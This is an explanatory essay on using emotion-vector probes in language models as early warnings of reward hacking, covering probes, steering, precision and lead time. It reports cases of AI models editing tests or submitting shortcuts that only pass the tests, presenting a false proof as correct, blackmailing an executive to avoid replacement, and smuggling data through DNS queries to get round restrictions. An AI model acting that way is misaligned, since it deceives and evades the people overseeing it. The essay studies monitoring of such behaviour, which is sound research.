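# Can emotion-like signals inside a language model warn of reward hacking before it happens?

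## What a warning before reward hacking would have to do

Reward hacking, which some researchers call specification gaming, occurs when an AI system scores well on a task's measure of success without doing what the task was for. It is possible because developers can seldom measure what they want directly, so they train and test the system against a stand-in, such as a rating from another model or a set of automatic tests. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write the gap between the two as Δ = r* − r̃, where r* is the true worth of an output and r̃ is the score it receives. They describe reward hacking as a drift towards outputs with a high r̃ and a worse r*, and connect it with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

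Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent, a language model that can open, edit and run files, to repair a function that sorts dates wrongly. A test file calls the function on a few dates and compares the result with the right order, and the job counts as done when every test passes. The agent can correct the function, or it can change the expected order in the test file to whatever the broken function returns. The tests pass either way, but in the second case the function still doesn't work. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for this behaviour, gives the agent a folder with the problem, a solution file, some test cases and the testing script, and lets it edit all of them.

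A warning of reward hacking needs a definition of what counts as a hack. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) defines it by what the agent does, so an agent that tampers with the tests has hacked even if its final answer is correct, while an agent that only reads the test files has not. A definition based on the outcome would count fewer runs as hacks, so a monitor would have a different set of runs to catch.

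Developers would like to know that a run is heading towards reward hacking before it happens. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) proposes one possible early warning, a spike in the model's internal patterns linked to desperation or panic.

### Activations, probes and steering

A language model handles text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every token it reads or writes, the model computes one or more long lists of numbers, called activations, at each layer of the network. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) examined Gemma 2 27B, an open model with 46 layers, where the main list at each layer holds 4,608 numbers. Each of these lists can be treated as a point in a space of 4,608 dimensions. Many concepts correspond roughly to directions in that space, so that the further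 a point lies along a concept's direction, the more the concept bears on the text at that token.

An emotion vector is a direction of this kind. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) built emotion vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 12 stories on each of 100 topics, with a character who feels that emotion. They recorded the model's activations on these stories, averaged them for each emotion from the 50th token onwards, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. The resulting vector for "desperate" represents what the desperate stories share and the others lack. They then removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text, to strip out features unrelated to emotion. To test whether the vectors tracked meaning or just wording, they changed a single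 number in an otherwise fixed message. Anthropic reports that as a user's stated dose of Tylenol rose to dangerous levels, activation of the "afraid" vector rose and that of the "calm" vector fell, though this does not imply that the model feels anything.

One way researchers use such a direction is in a probe, which scores each token without changing the model's output. If h is the list of activations at a token and v is the direction, the probe multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products to get the score. Many probes learn v from labelled examples of the behaviour they are meant to detect, but an emotion vector comes from stories, so an alarm built on it would not have learned from examples of hacking.

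Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, replacing h with h + cv, where c sets the strength. Researchers then observe how the model's behaviour changes. If adding the desperation pattern makes a model cheat more often, the pattern can push the model towards cheating. But this doesn't show that the pattern strengthens before cheating without steering, or that it stays weak when the model is honest. A steering result is therefore weak evidence that a monitor would work. A direction that steers well may monitor poorly, and vice versa. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) found directions that steered models effectively but were only slightly better than random ones as monitors. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026), the direction that best revealed a property of Llama 3.1 70B was not the one that best controlled its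 tool use.

### Describing, accompanying and preceding

If the "desperate" score rises during a run that ends with an edited test, the rise supports at least three different claims. It is easy to mistake evidence for one of them for evidence of another.

The signal may reflect only the agent's situation, such as text about failing tests. It would then rise just as high in a run where the agent meets the same failures and reports them honestly. In an example from Anthropic that involves no hack, the "desperate" vector activates deep in a coding session when Claude detects that it is using up its token budget. Ruling out this explanation requires comparing hacking runs with honest runs on the same task at the same stage. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) makes a similar comparison in a related setting, where one AI agent presses another to reveal a secret over up to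 20 rounds. It scores each call to the model only against calls from the same scenario and round, so a signal that reflected only the scenario and round would do no better than guessing.

The signal may rise only as the model writes the cheating code. It could then be useful for detecting the hack, but it would leave no time to prevent it. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily standard scoring hides the difference between detection and early warning. The paper examines a simpler failure, in which a model gets stuck repeating itself until it reaches its length limit. A rule that fired only on the last permitted token separated looping responses from healthy ones almost perfectly, even though it fired too late to warn anyone.

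A signal warns of a hack only if it is higher before the hack begins than at the comparable moment in runs that stay honest. Even then, some early alarms happen by chance. De Negri and colleagues also tested alarms that fired at random. Among the looping responses in which one fired, 17% to 34%, depending on the model, had their first alarm before the loop started. A monitor has to do better than that chance rate.

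A signal can also come early but track something other than cheating. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, studied an agent whose tests were impossible to pass honestly. They extracted one direction from sentences in which the agent moved towards a hack and another from sentences in which it declined to. The two directions partly overlapped, with a cosine similarity of 0.35, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Both kinds of sentence tend to come shortly before the agent acts, at a decision point, and the shared part seems largely to track the approach of an action. Raghav had a similar problem, since his probe also flagged disclosures that the rules allowed. An emotion vector that rises whenever the agent is about to act would catch hacks early, but it would also raise false alarms on many honest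 runs.

### Where the clock starts

Lead time is the number of tokens or steps between an alarm and the act it warns of. Reward hacking can take several steps, so the lead time depends on which step the researcher counts as the act. After its tests fail, the coding agent writes in its chain of thought, the reasoning text a model produces before it answers or acts, that it could change the expected order of the dates. It later edits the test file and then submits the work. An alarm between the remark and the edit has a negative lead time for the first mention of cheating, a positive one for the edit, and a longer one for the submission.

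The monitor also has to be compared with a different alternative for each event. Once the agent has mentioned cheating in its reasoning, a second model that reads the text can raise the alarm without access to activations, so the internal signal's lead over the first mention measures what it adds. Whether an overseer can keep the test file intact depends on the signal's lead over the edit. Its lead over submission determines only whether someone can hold the work back, which a plain comparison of the files before and after would often allow as well. Because a signal that merely accompanies the edit still comes before the submission, any claim of early warning has to specify which event the signal precedes.

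The first mention of a hack is the hardest of the three to identify. Meek and colleagues reviewed sentences that a judge model had marked as hacking and found that some only considered a hack, which the agent sometimes went on to reject. A mention can also come after the decision. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) tested probes on the activations just before the first token of reasoning, on the hypothesis that a model may settle on an answer early and then write a justification for it. Some runs contain no mention at all, so a warning's lead time over it can't be measured.

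In their study of loops, De Negri and colleagues placed the onset at the loop's first token, before any repetition shows in the text, and they note that a later onset would lengthen every lead time. The median first alarm from trained probes came 137 to 232 tokens before the onset on two models and shortly after it on a third. The timing of the signal seems to vary between models for reward hacking too. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned models on examples of hacking and then scored them token by token. The signal was strongest early in the reasoning of a Llama model and late in that of a Qwen model.

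How far ahead a probe has to predict also matters. Raghav used probes to predict whether the agent would leak the secret in the current call, in the current or next round, or at any point in the episode. The probe was nearly perfect for the current call on one model, but only modestly accurate for the current or next round and weak for the whole episode.

### Sensitivity, false alarms and precision

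The sensitivity of an alarm, s, is the share of hacking runs on which it sounds. For a warning, only alarms before the chosen event should count. The false-positive rate, f, is the share of honest runs on which it sounds. The base rate, p, is the share of all runs in which reward hacking occurs. Together they give the precision, the share of alarms that reward hacking follows:

precision = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

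The numerator is the share of all runs in which the model hacks and the alarm sounds. The denominator adds the share in which the alarm sounds but the model stays honest. Precision is therefore the probability that the model hacks in a run where the alarm sounds. It depends on p, the share of runs with hacking, as well as on the monitor. When hacking is rare, there are so many honest runs that even a low false-alarm rate f can produce more false alarms than true ones.

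The base rate of reward hacking varies a lot. In Meek and colleagues' experiment, the model Qwen3.5-27B hacked in 27% of runs on the impossible tests, and in 2% when the prompt included principles against reward hacking. A warning's precision depends on the base rate, so a figure from tests built to provoke cheating is a poor guide to its precision in ordinary work.

A false-positive rate can be measured per step or per run, and the per-run rate can be much higher. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) calculates that if steps are independent, an alarm that sounds on 5% of honest steps will sound at least once in 40% of honest ten-step runs and 64% of twenty-step runs. Steps in a real run resemble one another, so the true figure may be lower, but runs can also be much longer, up to 120 turns in Meek and colleagues' study. Raghav's probe caught 82% of leaks on one model at a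 threshold that flagged 5% of harmless calls, yet stopping the agent at any alarm would have halted most harmless episodes. Setting a threshold also requires enough honest runs, and Gao calculates that it takes at least 59 independent ones to guarantee, with 95% confidence, a false-positive rate of no more than 5%.

Papers on probes usually report the AUC (also written AUROC) before any of these quantities. The AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. The AUC is convenient because it needs no threshold, but for the same reason an operator can't use it to predict how an alarm will behave. Gao tested a monitor for agents that might obey malicious instructions planted in the results of their tools. Its AUC was 0.92, but with the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate,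 it caught none of the 38 cases where the agent obeyed. The AUC also doesn't measure timing. In De Negri and colleagues' study, the trained probes scored above 0.99 on all three models, including the one where most alarms came late.

### Valence, arousal and the comparison with people

Psychologists commonly place emotions on two axes, valence and arousal. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes valence as running from negative to positive and arousal from calm to excited. Desperation is negative and high in arousal, gloom is negative and low, and calm is mildly positive and low. Sofroniew and colleagues found that two of the main axes along which their 171 vectors differ resemble these, with correlations of 0.81 with human ratings of valence and 0.66 with ratings of arousal. Hollowell repeated the work on Gemma 2 27B and obtained 0.72 and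 0.67. The valence axis appeared consistently across layers and with smaller sets of emotions, but the arousal axis appeared only with the full set and in late layers, and he did not count it as replicated. A monitor's "desperate" score may therefore rise because the text is negative, because it is intense, or because of something particular to desperation.

In people, arousal also means the bodily activation that comes with an emotion, and psychologists have measured it before choices for decades. The usual measure is the anticipatory skin conductance response, a rise in sweating in the seconds before a person chooses. Antonio Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis holds that such bodily signals, learned from past outcomes, guide decisions. This research is a useful comparison because researchers faced the same problem of working out whether a signal that rises before some bad choices predicts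 the choice or only reflects the risk of the available options. Their experiments also record the signal separately from the choice and establish when the person chooses, which work on models often fails to do.

The analogy between sweat and emotion vectors is weak in several ways. The bodily pathway that produces sweat is much the same from person to person, whereas an emotion vector depends on which stories and which layer researchers chose to derive it. People in these experiments learn over many trials which options hurt them, but a model's weights normally stay fixed during a run, even though its record of failed attempts grows.

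The largest difference may be that a person's arousal carries over from one moment to the next. Sofroniew and colleagues found that a model's emotion vectors are mostly local, and reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the current or coming phrase, including that of a character in a document. They looked for a lasting emotional state of the model's own and found no convincing evidence of one, though they say the model may store it in a form their probes don't detect. A warning in a model might then be a brief spike rather than a slow build-up. Meek and colleagues found something similar with their hacking direction, where the highest score in the stretch before a hack was more informative than the average.

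## Claude Sonnet 4.5 on coding tests it cannot honestly pass

The proposal to use emotion vectors as an early warning rests mainly on one set of experiments. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 coding tasks whose requirements no honest solution could meet, and tracked the activation of the "desperate" vector while the model worked. In the run they describe in detail, activation rose as attempts failed and spiked when the model considered cheating. Adding the vector to the model's activations also made the model cheat more often. The experiments provide good evidence that the vector responds to meaning and can change behaviour. They provide much less evidence about how often its activation rises in runs that stay honest, which is what an operator would most need to know when deciding whether to switch on a monitor.

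### Making a vector out of stories

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the stories under a prompt that barred the emotion word and its direct synonyms, because otherwise the vector might have captured little more than a word. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) describes the example for "desperate", in which a man has lost his job, his wife has left him and he faces arrest. The 205,200 stories covered the same topics for every emotion, because the vector might have tracked debt if only the desperate characters had money trouble.

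Hollowell followed the same recipe for Gemma and sets out its steps. The averages start at the 50th token because the emotion should be clear by then. If m_e is the average over the 1,200 stories for an emotion e, and m is the average over all 171 emotions, the vector is:

v_e = m_e − m

Features that all the stories share, such as being short fiction about a character in some emotional state, appear in both terms and largely cancel.

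For the clean-up with neutral text, the researchers run the model on dialogues between a person and an AI, and find the main directions u₁, u₂, … u_k along which its activations differ from one dialogue to another. They take enough of these directions to account for half the variance, and subtract the part of the emotion vector that lies along each:

v_e′ = v_e − (v_e · u₁)u₁ − … − (v_e · u_k)u_k

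In Gemma, this removed 18% of the variance in the vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues used a layer about two-thirds of the way through Claude, and Hollowell chose layer 31 of Gemma's 46 to match.

A score on such a vector measures how much more a text resembles the desperate stories than the average emotional story, so a score of zero has no natural meaning. A coding transcript also resembles none of the stories very closely. Hollowell had this problem when he scored 12 emotional scenarios in Gemma. The raw scores picked out the right emotion in none of them, because some vectors scored high on everything. After he subtracted each vector's average, the right emotion was among the top 15 in all 12. He chose that correction after the first test had failed, so he treats it as a clue and not as a finding. Before setting any alarm, an operator would need to make a similar correction using a stock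 of ordinary coding runs.

### What the vectors respond to

The Tylenol test is the best evidence that the vectors track more than wording, since only the stated dose changed. Sofroniew and colleagues took the reading immediately before the model's answer, so the "afraid" vector reflected the danger before the model had written anything about it.

In the same study, readings at the token just before a reply predicted the reply's emotion with a correlation of 0.87, against 0.59 for readings at the user's last token. These figures, which Hollowell compares with his own, correspond to about 76% and 35% of the variance. Much of a reply's tone therefore seems to be set as the model's turn begins. This is encouraging for early warning, but a vector that predicts an anxious reply doesn't necessarily predict a dishonest one. In a long coding run, the hack may also come thousands of tokens after the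 start of the turn.

A "desperate" score could also reflect something specific to desperation, beyond how negative and intense the text is. The two axes that resemble valence and arousal account for about 27% and 14% of the variation among the 171 vectors, so more than half of the variation lies along other axes.

A more serious doubt is whether the vectors detect much beyond a text's vocabulary. Barenholtz repeated the emotion test with static word embeddings, fixed lists of numbers that record which words tend to occur together. These ignore context, and he averaged them over each story. Because the original stories are not public, he used 709 stories from an independent reconstruction covering 12 emotions. On topics held back for testing, the averaged word vectors separated each emotion from the others with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88. They assigned 41% to 51% of the stories to the right emotion,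 compared with 8% for a uniform guess. The ban on emotion words had removed "desperate" from the stories but not the words for events that suggest it, such as an arrest, a lost job or a wife leaving.

Barenholtz acknowledges that averaged word vectors can't explain the Tylenol result, in which the words hardly change, and that they have no bearing on steering. They are still a baseline that a monitor using emotion vectors should beat. An agent whose tests keep failing fills its transcript with error messages and words like "still" and "again". A program that counted such words might raise the alarm at the same time as the emotion vector, with very little computation and no access to the model's activations.

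Single-token readings are another weak point, at least in Gemma. Hollowell ran his vectors over 47,274 ordinary documents. For 90 of the 171 vectors, the highest reading fell on a numeral, a punctuation mark, a blank space or a function word such as "the". Most of the top passages for "desperate" had no relevant emotional content. The readings fell on words like "don't" and "couldn't", and one of the passages came from a patent for a combustion engine. These are the extremes of 25 million tokens, and whole passages fared much better than single tokens. Sofroniew and colleagues report that Claude's vectors respond most strongly to passages with a clear link to the emotion. But a monitor that runs all day on many agents will also read many millions of tokens, and if it raises an alarm at any single high reading, it will react to the same kind of extremes.

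### The list-summing run

Sofroniew and colleagues describe a run in which they asked Claude to write a function that adds up a list of numbers within an impossibly tight time limit. Claude's first solution was correct but too slow. After more failures, it noticed that the lists in the tests all shared a mathematical property that allowed a shortcut. If every list were evenly spaced, for example, a function could add the first number to the last and multiply by half the length of the list, without reading the numbers in between. Claude submitted the shortcut, which passes the tests quickly but gives wrong answers on most other lists.

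This kind of hack leaves the test file unchanged, so comparing the files before and after would reveal no tampering. An overseer would have to read the function closely, or read the reasoning that led to it. A signal from inside the model would therefore be more useful here than when the agent rewrites the tests.

The "desperate" vector's activation was low during the first attempt. It rose after each failure, spiked when the model considered cheating, and subsided once the shortcut had passed the tests. An alarm based on the rise after failures could therefore give earlier warning than one based on the spike.

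Only the climb before the spike could warn of cheating earlier than the text, because the model had not yet mentioned a shortcut. But the failed tests that drove the climb were also in the log, and a count of them would have risen at the same moments. The vector would be more useful than this count if, between two runs with the same number of failures, it were higher in the one that later cheats. Testing that requires more than a single run.

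The spike is easier to connect with cheating, but harder to use as a warning because it came as the model considered the shortcut. If the model reasons in a written chain of thought, a second model reading it could raise the alarm at about the same time. Emotion vectors also reflect the text the model is about to write, so the spike may begin slightly before the first mention of the shortcut. A lead of a few tokens would be enough for software to pause the agent, but not for a person to step in. The spike gives more warning of the later steps, since the model still had to write the shortcut, run the tests and hand in the work.

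The vector's activation fell once the tests passed, even though the function still didn't do its job. This suggests that the vector tracks passing tests rather than working code. The fall comes too late to warn anyone, and an honest solution that passed would presumably have caused the same fall, so an overseer couldn't use it to tell a hack from a success either.

All of this comes from one transcript, which the researchers picked because it illustrates the pattern well. It shows that a rise can come before a hack, but not what share of hacks have such a rise or what share of honest failures also have one.

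### A signal with no lasting state behind it

The climb in the "desperate" vector during the list-summing run could come entirely from the text, rather than from pressure building up inside the model as it might in a programmer. The vectors that Sofroniew and colleagues built are mostly local, and may track a character's emotions during a story and then Claude's own again once it ends. The climb is compatible with this, because the model computes its activations afresh at every token with access to everything written so far, and the transcript contains more for the vector to respond to after five failures than after one.

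The researchers also looked for a more lasting state by training a different probe to read a character's chronic emotional condition rather than the emotion of the moment. Hollowell reports that the passages it scored highest had little discernible emotion and that its readings on ordinary documents were very low. The researchers concluded that the probe had overfitted, meaning it had learned quirks of its training examples. A lasting state might still exist where the emotion vectors would not detect it, either in a combination of several directions or in the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results that a model uses when it refers back to earlier text.

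Because the signal is local, it matters how often a monitor reads the vector and how it combines the readings. One reading at the end of each step could miss a spike in the middle of the reasoning, and an average over the whole run would dilute it. The obvious alternative is to use the peak. Meek and colleagues found that scores on their hacking direction became especially volatile in the stretch before a hack, and they hypothesized that the peak anticipates hacking better than the average does. But they derived that direction from examples of hacking. Given where Gemma's emotion vectors peak, the same rule applied to "desperate" might mostly pick up stray contractions and numerals. An average over a short moving window is probably the sensible compromise, though it would raise the alarm slightly later.

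### Adding desperation and taking away calm

The steering experiments are the strongest part of the study. Sofroniew and colleagues found that, across a set of similar impossible coding tasks, steering with the "desperate" vector increased reward hacking, while steering with "calm" reduced it. According to secondary accounts of the paper, "desperate" raised the rate from roughly 5% to 70%. An effect of that size is hard to attribute to general disruption of the model's activations, which would make it worse at most things, including finding clever shortcuts, and would not explain why "calm" had the opposite effect.

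When the researchers reduced the "calm" vector, Claude cheated more, wrote capitalised outbursts and asked itself whether it was supposed to cheat. When they increased the "desperate" vector, cheating rose by as much, but in some runs the reasoning was composed and methodical and showed no sign of emotion. An overseer who scanned the text for agitation would have missed those runs, but one who looked for a plan to exploit the tests might have caught them, because the reasoning was still about a shortcut.

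This result is limited support for a monitor, because the researchers induced the desperation in the runs where Claude's text stayed calm. Those runs show that a high desperation reading can accompany calm prose, but they don't establish that Claude ever has a high reading that its text doesn't reveal when no one has induced it. A monitor would help with such cases only if they occur naturally.

The same paper includes a blackmail test in which Claude plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Claude learns from the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios, though the released version rarely does. Steering towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised the rate to 72%, and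 steering the other way reduced it to zero, according to *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026).

In an unsteered run, the "desperate" vector spiked as the model reasoned that it had only seven minutes left and decided on blackmail. It had also activated earlier, when the model read an email in which the executive begged a colleague to keep quiet about the affair. That earlier activation reflected the executive's desperation. An alarm based on a simple threshold would have gone off both times, and an agent that reads customer complaints all day could trigger it continually.

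Moderate steering with "anger" increased blackmail, but strong steering led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. A count of blackmail alone would record the stronger steering as an improvement. Reducing the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail, so nervousness, though unpleasant, appears to have held the model back. A monitor that added up all the negative emotions would therefore indicate lower risk when "nervous" fell, even though blackmail increased in this setting. "Calm" and "nervous" also can't be treated as opposite ends of one scale for this purpose, since reducing either led to more blackmail. Any warning from these vectors will have to come from particular emotions, and the operator will have to find out which ones matter for each kind of misbehaviour.

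### Why a large steering effect is not yet a warning

A monitor depends on what the model does when the vector's activation rises on its own, which can differ greatly from what the model does when steering raises it.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 ordinary runs on impossible tasks end in a hack. Every run contains repeated failures, so the "desperate" vector may well rise in all of them. If it does, an alarm triggered by that rise would catch all 50 hacks but also sound in the 950 honest runs. Its precision would be 5%, the same as picking runs at random. This would not contradict the steering result. Desperation could cause cheating and still be useless as a warning, because it is present in nearly every run and something else determines which runs end in a hack. The steering experiments are a good reason to test whether this vector can serve as a warning, but that test still has to be done.

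Steering may also push the model harder, or in a different pattern, than normal use does. The standard method, as Meek and colleagues note, shifts every token by the same amount, but the vector's activation rose and fell during the list-summing run. For their own hacking direction, they also used activation capping, which trims the activations only when the score passes a threshold, and only by the excess. Capping "desperate" in otherwise ordinary runs would be a useful test of whether its natural peaks contribute to reward hacking. If reward hacking didn't fall, the peaks would look more like a by-product of being stuck.

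Some evidence suggests that pressure from the prompt does not increase cheating in the way the steering results might imply. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on versions of Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle that contained a hidden solution and an exploitable bug. Some prompts only told the agent to win, while others promised rewards and punishments or told it that its existence depended on winning. The Claude and Gemini models cheated less under the more stressful prompts. There were only ten games for each combination of model, puzzle and prompt, and hack rates cannot show whether the threats raised anything like the "desperate" vector. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a more threatening situation makes a model more desperate and therefore more likely to cheat.

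### Emotions, concepts or situations

Two psychologists, Goldenberg and Gross, dispute that the vectors have to do with emotion at all. They argue that emotions both interpret a situation and reorganise how a person responds to it. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body for action, and these changes last long enough to shape a whole episode of behaviour. Goldenberg and Gross accept that Claude does something like the interpreting, but they see no reorganising, because the model processes each token through the same fixed sequence of computations whatever the state of its emotion vectors. In their view, the vectors affect the output as any other feature of the context does.

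They are also suspicious of how consistent the vectors are. Brain-imaging studies have not found a consistent signature for each human emotion, and a review of hundreds of them did not link particular emotions to particular brain regions. The same emotion looks different from one person and one occasion to the next. They conclude that a single stable vector for fear more likely reflects the model's knowledge of the concept than a state of being afraid.

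Sofroniew and colleagues already concede much of this. They define "functional emotions" as patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on those of people under the influence of an emotion and produced by representations of emotion concepts. They make no claim about whether the model feels anything, and their definition doesn't require attention to narrow or decisions to speed up. The two sides agree that the vectors represent concepts and influence what the model does, but disagree about whether to call that emotion.

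A probe can be useful whatever its target is called, so operators can leave most of this dispute to psychologists and philosophers. The tidiness even helps, because an operator wants a direction that means the same thing in every run. The lack of persistence matters more, because a reading that disappears with the next phrase gives an operator less information. It also matters whose emotion the model is representing, as the example of the begging executive shows. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) examines when an emotional state belongs to an agent rather than just being represented somewhere within it.

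Another objection matters more directly for monitoring. In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) suggests that the model may organise its activations around situations, such as having few options left, facing a strict limit or being watched. People describe these situations in emotional language, so a vector built from emotional stories would detect them. On this account, "desperate" means roughly "stuck with no way forward", and the situation causes both the high reading on the "desperate" vector and the hack.

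Peiris argues that if desperation were driving the cheating, more desperation should have made Claude's behaviour visibly desperate, yet it stayed composed in some of the runs where it cheated. That inference seems hasty. Claude's training may have taught it to always write in an even tone, in which case a vector could change its choice without changing its prose, so the composed runs fit either account. Sofroniew and colleagues themselves warn that training a model to suppress emotional expression could teach it to mask what remains underneath.

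The accounts make different predictions about how well the vector would work as an alarm. If the situation causes both the high reading and the hack, readings will still correlate with hacking across a mixed batch of tasks, because hopeless tasks will produce higher readings and more hacking. Among runs of the same task that are equally stuck, the correlation should largely disappear. An operator could then use the monitor to identify tasks likely to provoke cheating, but not to predict which runs will cheat. If desperation itself also contributes to hacking, runs with higher readings should cheat more often even when the situation is the same.

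The hacking and declining directions overlap in Qwen3.5-27B, and Meek and colleagues suspect that the overlap partly reflects pressure to finish the turn or the task. This makes the first possibility hard to dismiss. If the "desperate" vector reflects the same pressure, it would be high before a model honestly gives up as well as before it hacks.

### The early-warning proposal

Sofroniew and colleagues propose that developers measure emotion vectors during training or deployment and check the model's output more closely when desperation or panic spikes.

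The best argument for monitoring the desperation vector is that it could catch hacks nobody anticipated. A model under pressure may find a trick that isn't on any list of known hacks, but a desperate reaction could accompany many different tricks. The same vector affected both reward hacking and blackmail, which have little in common on the surface, and it was built without examples of either. Reading it takes one multiplication and one addition per number in the activations, which is trivial compared with the computation needed to run the model. Since an alarm only prompts a closer look, the monitor could be useful even with a false alarm rate that would be unacceptable if each alarm shut the agent down.

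The proposal is untested. Sofroniew and colleagues did not read the vector at a fixed point before any hack in a batch of unselected runs and check how well it predicted which runs would cheat. They also did not report how often the vector rises in runs that stay honest, or set a threshold for the alarm. Without this information, nobody can calculate the alarm's precision.

Suppose that an alarm catches 80% of hacks in time and also sounds in 20% of honest runs. If 5% of runs involve a hack, about one alarm in six is followed by a hack. That might be good enough if another model then reads the transcript. If only 0.5% of runs involve a hack, which may be closer to everyday work, about one alarm in fifty is followed by a hack. The operator would then be reviewing a fifth of all honest runs to find a few hacks, and might do better to review runs in which many tests had failed.

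A threshold would also need regular updating, because a level that counts as a spike in one version of a model may be unremarkable in the next. Post-training, the stage at which a developer shapes a model into an assistant, made Claude Sonnet 4.5's "gloomy" and "broody" vectors more active and its "exasperated" vector less so. Sofroniew and colleagues compared the vectors' readings before and after this stage, and Hollowell gives the correlations as 0.83 for neutral scenarios and 0.67 for challenging ones. The readings therefore changed more in the challenging scenarios, which are the ones a monitor is meant for.

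Another of their suggestions could make the monitor harder to maintain. They think that teaching models not to associate failing tests with desperation might reduce hacking. If a developer did that, the vector would rise less in the runs where the monitor relies on it. The monitor could then miss any remaining hacks, and the developer would have to test it on new examples before trusting it again.

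In the meantime, the signal may be easier to use for finding badly framed training tasks than for predicting reward hacking. Anthropic writes in its system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, that signs of negative affect sometimes helped it find and fix such tasks. This use requires no advance warning, because a task can still be fixed after the model has attempted it. The card also describes negative emotion vectors rising before reward hacking "in some cases", but gives no rate.

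## Claude Mythos Preview in long runs of failure

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview says in its summary of findings that representations of negative affect "precede behaviors like reward hacking", with desperation mounting over repeated failures and dropping once the model hacks the test. The detailed section limits this claim to "some cases" and doesn't give the number of hacks examined. The weaker claim is safer to rely on, because the detailed section describes only two transcripts at length, and the model doesn't game a set of coding tests in either of them.

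The two transcripts are still useful because the "desperate" vector rose in both, but one ended with a false proof and the other with an apology.

### An inequality with no proof

The first task was to prove an algebraic inequality that cannot be proved as stated. The model quickly noticed that the problem was underspecified, but tried to prove it anyway. The "desperate" vector rose steadily over the failed attempts and stayed high while the model said it was giving up but kept trying, writing "ugh" and "I'm stuck" several times.

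Then the model settled on a trivial version of the problem, in which the free variables are all zero. This is a little like replacing the false claim that x² + y is at least 0 for every x and y with the claim that 0 is at least 0. The "desperate" reading dropped when the model committed to this plan. The model went over the plan 56 times, and the reading spiked again during a brief passage of doubt about whether it would work. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" readings rose towards the end, as the model confidently presented an incorrect final proof.

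An alarm set to go off at a high "desperate" reading would have sounded during the failed attempts, before the model committed to the trivial version. I would count that warning as correct, because passing off a special case as a general proof is an attempt to satisfy the task without doing it. The model could instead have reported the flaw it had already found. But the alarm would have added little to the transcript, where the model was already writing that it was stuck. The model could also still have given up honestly after the alarm sounded.

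The reading was also lower for most of the time the model worked on its substitute proof. To an operator who checked only the current value during those 56 iterations, the model would have seemed to have recovered. An alarm on this vector would therefore have to stay on after the first high reading until someone had looked at the run. The later spike gave operators a second chance to step in before the model presented its answer, though by then the model had already written the trivial plan in the text.

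### 847 attempts with a broken tool

In the second run Anthropic describes, the model had a simple question to answer, but the command-line tool it needed returned nothing. The "frustrated" signal peaked within about a dozen failed commands, while "desperate" rose slowly over the 847 attempts, fluctuating later on. The model tried writing its output into file names, opening network ports, and smuggling data out through DNS queries, the look-ups computers use to find web addresses. Near the end, "sorry" rose as the model drafted and redrafted an apology for being unable to answer.

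An alarm on either vector would have been a false warning of reward hacking, because the model admitted that it had no answer. The "frustrated" alarm would, however, have correctly indicated a fault very early, with more than 800 attempts still to come. A rule that counted empty outputs would have caught the fault just as early, without access to the activations.

The "desperate" alarm is harder to judge as true or false, because that depends on whether it is meant to warn only of cheating or of any attempt to force a way past an obstacle. Sending data through DNS queries is a known way around network restrictions, and the operator of a locked-down system might well want to know about it.

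The text of this run also contained plenty of warning signs. The model wrote code comments such as "# This is getting desperate". Emotion vectors mostly reflect nearby text, so some of the rise may come from the model's own use of the word "desperate". Anthropic reports that negative affect in such runs often appears in the output as well as in the activations.

Probe readings do not always match the emotion in the text. In a separate test on 450 questions about the model's own circumstances, Anthropic compared probe readings with another model's ratings of the emotion in the replies. The correlation was 0.46 for valence and 0.18 for calm, so the probes could be detecting something the text does not show. But where only the probes found elevated negative affect, the model was mostly describing an emotion without expressing it. This would be another source of false alarms for a monitor.

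### How the curves were drawn

The timing in both transcripts comes from charts of processed readings. The processing can create an apparent lead where none exists, or hide a real one.

Anthropic converted the readings to z-scores. If x is the reading at a token, μ the average reading and σ the standard deviation, then:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Subtracting a mean μ and dividing by a standard deviation σ puts vectors with different ranges on the same axis. The captions do not specify which tokens μ and σ come from, which matters a great deal for a monitor. If they come from the transcript itself, every run averages zero and has some stretches above it, even when nothing goes wrong. A live monitor also couldn't calculate the score, because it would need readings from later in the run. If μ and σ come from a set of ordinary transcripts, a score of 2 means the same thing in every run, so an operator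 can set a threshold.

The charts also show a rolling mean, which replaces each reading with the average over a window of tokens. The window was 500 tokens for the inequality and 2,000 for the broken tool. The captions also don't specify whether the window is trailing, covering only the tokens up to the current one, or centred, covering half a window on either side.

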